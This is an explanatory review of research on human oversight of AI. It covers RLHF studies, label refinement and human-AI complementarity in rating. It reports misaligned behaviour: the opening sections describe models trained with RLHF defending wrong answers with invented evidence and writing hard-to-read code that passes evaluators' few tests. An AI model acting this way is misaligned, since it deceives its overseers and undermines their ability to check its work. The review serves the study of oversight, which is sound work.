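Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 3,700 words and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right, though most people would need about 15 minutes to read the passage. In the other task, students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. All the evaluators practised on warm-up examples and earned more for correct decisions.

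The raters judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbots. For the programming task, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, which imitated how the students checked code.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs they accepted, before and after |
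| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, specific reward model | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

RLHF barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of them. Evaluators spent as long or slightly longer on the outputs produced after RLHF, so lack of effort does not explain the increase. After RLHF, the reading model supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The programming model wrote code that was hard to follow but passed the few tests evaluators thought of.

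The first row shows how this affects a vote. Suppose nine evaluators judge independently and all wrong answers are equally convincing. Before RLHF, one evaluator accepts 41% of wrong answers and a majority of nine accepts 29%. After RLHF, one evaluator accepts 65% and the majority accepts 83%.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspect the code and doubt that ordinary RLHF would have such a large effect. During training, the code cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained the information needed to answer. The reward model did not receive the passages. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to write convincing answers.

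When Chandna and colleagues used a newer model, restored the full passages and made some smaller fixes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only the version with the general reward model and did not repeat the human study. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall as the reward rose, so the original result also depends on details other than the missing text.

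*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team, who say that shortening inputs is common in training. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people without time to check a long text.

The finding that evaluators accepted more wrong answers stands despite the critique, but the likely cause is now RLHF with a reward that cannot track whether answers are correct, rather than RLHF in general. Developers risk creating the same problem when they collect preferences on tasks their raters cannot judge, although a capable model given the full text might still learn to answer correctly.

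### Using weak judgements to repair examples

Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and then train the model on comparisons between its responses. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt tested both stages with unreliable raters in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (2025). In most of their experiments, a small language model stood in for the rater, writing the example answers for a larger model and later comparing the larger model's responses. The tasks were school maths, database queries and following instructions safely.

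Supervised fine-tuning still worked fairly well. The larger model did better than the flawed examples it learned from, though not as well as when it learned from correct ones. The second stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), added little or no improvement. Ye and colleagues trace this to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The model overfitted to the rater's mistakes when the penalty was weak, and could not change enough to unlearn the errors in the examples when it was strong. DPO did help when a perfect rater made the comparisons.

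Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to improve the examples:

1. Split the example answers into two halves and train a model on each.
2. Have each model answer the questions in the half it has not seen, so that it cannot repeat memorised mistakes.
3. Ask the rater to compare each new answer with the existing one.
4. Replace existing answers when the rater prefers the new ones, up to 15% of the dataset per round, giving priority to the most confident choices.
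5. Train a fresh model on the revised examples, and repeat.

With this method, a mistaken comparison spoils one example among many, and each new model starts without the errors of the previous one. The method beat DPO in all four simulated settings, but its gains over supervised fine-tuning were all below ten percentage points. The rater's judgements were still necessary, because replacing answers without a comparison made the model worse.

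Ye and colleagues then tried it with people, who had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers and up to a minute for each comparison. One worker explained "random forest", a machine-learning method, as a forest missing from maps, and another replaced this with the model's correct explanation. After two rounds, DPO had improved the model somewhat, and refinement had improved it more. People could apparently compare these answers fairly well even in a hurry, so the study is only a weak test of supervision on tasks that are too hard for them. The researchers did not test RLHF with a separate reward model.

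Refinement improves the data only if raters choose the better answer more than half the time. Evaluators misled as often as those in the first row of the table above, who were wrong 58.5% of the time, would probably make the data worse.

*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes modifying the Bradley–Terry model instead, to account for how closely a rater's choices are likely to match their real preferences. In a test with unreliable raters, this produced preference models that gave more weight to factual accuracy. The modified model can discount judgements that raters were not equipped to make, without supplying the knowledge they lacked.

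### AI help for both routes

An AI model can supply some of that knowledge. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI-assisted form of each route. Rater assistance gives people critiques, evidence or other help while they judge. Hybridization collects human and AI ratings separately and selects which to use for each item. Methods for supervising models that may outperform their supervisors are still largely experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

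The researchers tested both forms on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. Trained fact-checkers had already marked each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It checked each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that gave the most common verdict.

The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 75.1% for one person and 80.6% for a majority vote of five or six people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human verdict for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain is small because the human majority was only about 11 points better on those sentences, which made up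 just 15% of the total. It may be slightly overstated, since the researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences.

Jain and colleagues then compared nine forms of AI help with no help. For two of these forms, the table shows how often individual raters were right on the 280 low-confidence sentences.

| What raters saw | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong | All 280 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
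| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Also the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% can be calculated from the other figures in its row. The AI's reasoning and verdict helped people most when the AI was right, but led them to accept its mistakes when it was wrong, which researchers call over-reliance. Search results and quotations without a conclusion were the only form of help that significantly raised accuracy overall. Showing people two AI arguments for opposite verdicts avoided over-reliance, but their accuracy was 64.9%, no better than with no help. In a separate test, paying people a bonus for accuracy did not reduce over-reliance.

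With evidence and a majority vote, people judged 84.5% of the low-confidence sentences correctly, and the combined system reached 91.3%, but this round was open to people who had done the task before. In a later round with practised raters, the combined system scored 90.3% when people had no help and 90.5% when they had evidence. Showing raters everything, including the AI's confidence, reduced individual accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

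Much of the apparent gain from evidence may therefore have come from practice. On the low-confidence sentences, unaided individuals scored 67.3% in the second round and 74.1% in the third, a larger gain than evidence had produced. The researchers did not assign practice at random, and better raters may have been more likely to return. Even so, ordinary rater training is a serious alternative to AI help on a task like this.

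### When help hides mistakes

Experiments from 2026 also support showing raters evidence rather than conclusions. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check details that an AI system had extracted from science articles, after deliberately making 30% of the details wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw its three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an AI explanation of the answer.

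Overall accuracy was 85.7% for people with the article, 83.1% for those with the paragraphs and 80.8% for those with an AI explanation, and the differences were not statistically significant. But people with an explanation accepted 86.5% of all answers, compared with 71.5% for those with the article and 64.7% for those with the paragraphs. These figures imply that people accepted about 59% of the wrong answers when they had an explanation, 26% when they had the article and 19% when they had the paragraphs. This problem doesn't show in overall accuracy because the explanations also led people to reject fewer correct answers. The test was harsh on explanations, since Irons and colleagues had instructed the AI to justify each answer.

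In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 crowd workers decided whether to use an AI system's verdict on a claim or research it further. They said the underlying evidence was the most useful information, but relied on it less often when they also saw an explanation. Giving raters both may therefore reduce the checking that the evidence was meant to encourage.

Giving raters several possible answers does not solve the problem either. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people an AI model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where the model had low confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, while the AI alone scored 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI's suggestions were correct, but when the suggestions were wrong, it rose by only 5.3 points, which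 was not statistically significant.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, found a clearer loss. It collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions, unsafe plans and deceptive AI behaviour. When Claude Sonnet was wrong, the plurality answer of three unaided people was right 36.7% of the time. This fell to 20.6% when people saw three of Sonnet's candidate answers in random order. With Gemini, which divided questions into smaller tasks and answered most of them in advance, the corresponding accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

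Overall accuracy hardly changed. It was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's candidates and 64.5% with Gemini's subtasks. People with help agreed with the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, so their accuracy fell on the cases it got wrong. Shi and colleagues did not design these comparisons to identify cause and effect, but the falls are large and match the smaller experiments. The falls matter more for oversight than the averages do, because people add nothing by repeating an answer the AI has already given.

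### Whether people and AI make different mistakes

People and AI models seem to make different mistakes. In Shi and colleagues' data, human errors had a correlation of 0.41 with a model's errors, while the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.60. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) found a wider gap in detecting synthetic images presented as legal evidence. The correlation between a person being right and a model being right was 0.26 to 0.34, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 between models. By the formula for the effective number of raters, a person and a model with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about 1.5 independent raters, and two models with a correlation of 0.75 to only about 1.1.

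However, a low correlation does not show that people know something the AI doesn't, because someone who guesses at random also makes errors that are unrelated to anyone else's. Shi and colleagues' main estimate of the possible gain calls for the same caution. The human panel was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, so a selector that always chose correctly between them would raise accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. But if the questions were yes-or-no and Sonnet's accuracy were still 65.3%, a panel that tossed a coin would be right on half of Sonnet's errors, or 17% of all items, and no selector could identify those lucky answers in advance.

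The selectors that researchers have tried achieve little of the possible gain in accuracy. In Shi and colleagues' data, Sonnet was right and the people wrong on another 15.5% of items, so exactly one side was right on 28.2%. Always trusting Sonnet gives the right answer on 55% of those. To raise overall accuracy five points above that baseline, a selector would have to choose correctly on 73% of them. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help, the best selection rule for each was on average 0.3 points worse than always using the more accurate of the two sources. This is discouraging, especially because the researchers picked each rule knowing the test results.

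Xu and colleagues found almost as little improvement. Combining people's answers with those of GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items, and the model's confidence was little help in identifying those items.

Hybridization worked in the fact-checking experiment because people did better than the AI on sentences where the AI had low confidence. On Xu and colleagues' low-confidence questions, by contrast, unaided people did worse than the AI. The fact-checker was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, and people may outperform a stronger model on fewer sentences.

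The type of task may be a better guide than confidence. Shi and colleagues found that people corrected the AI relatively often on deceptive behaviour, while on questions of bias and fairness the AI was more often right when people were wrong. A project would need gold items from its own work to learn where its raters have an advantage, but Jain and colleagues expect reliable answers to become harder to collect as AI models improve.
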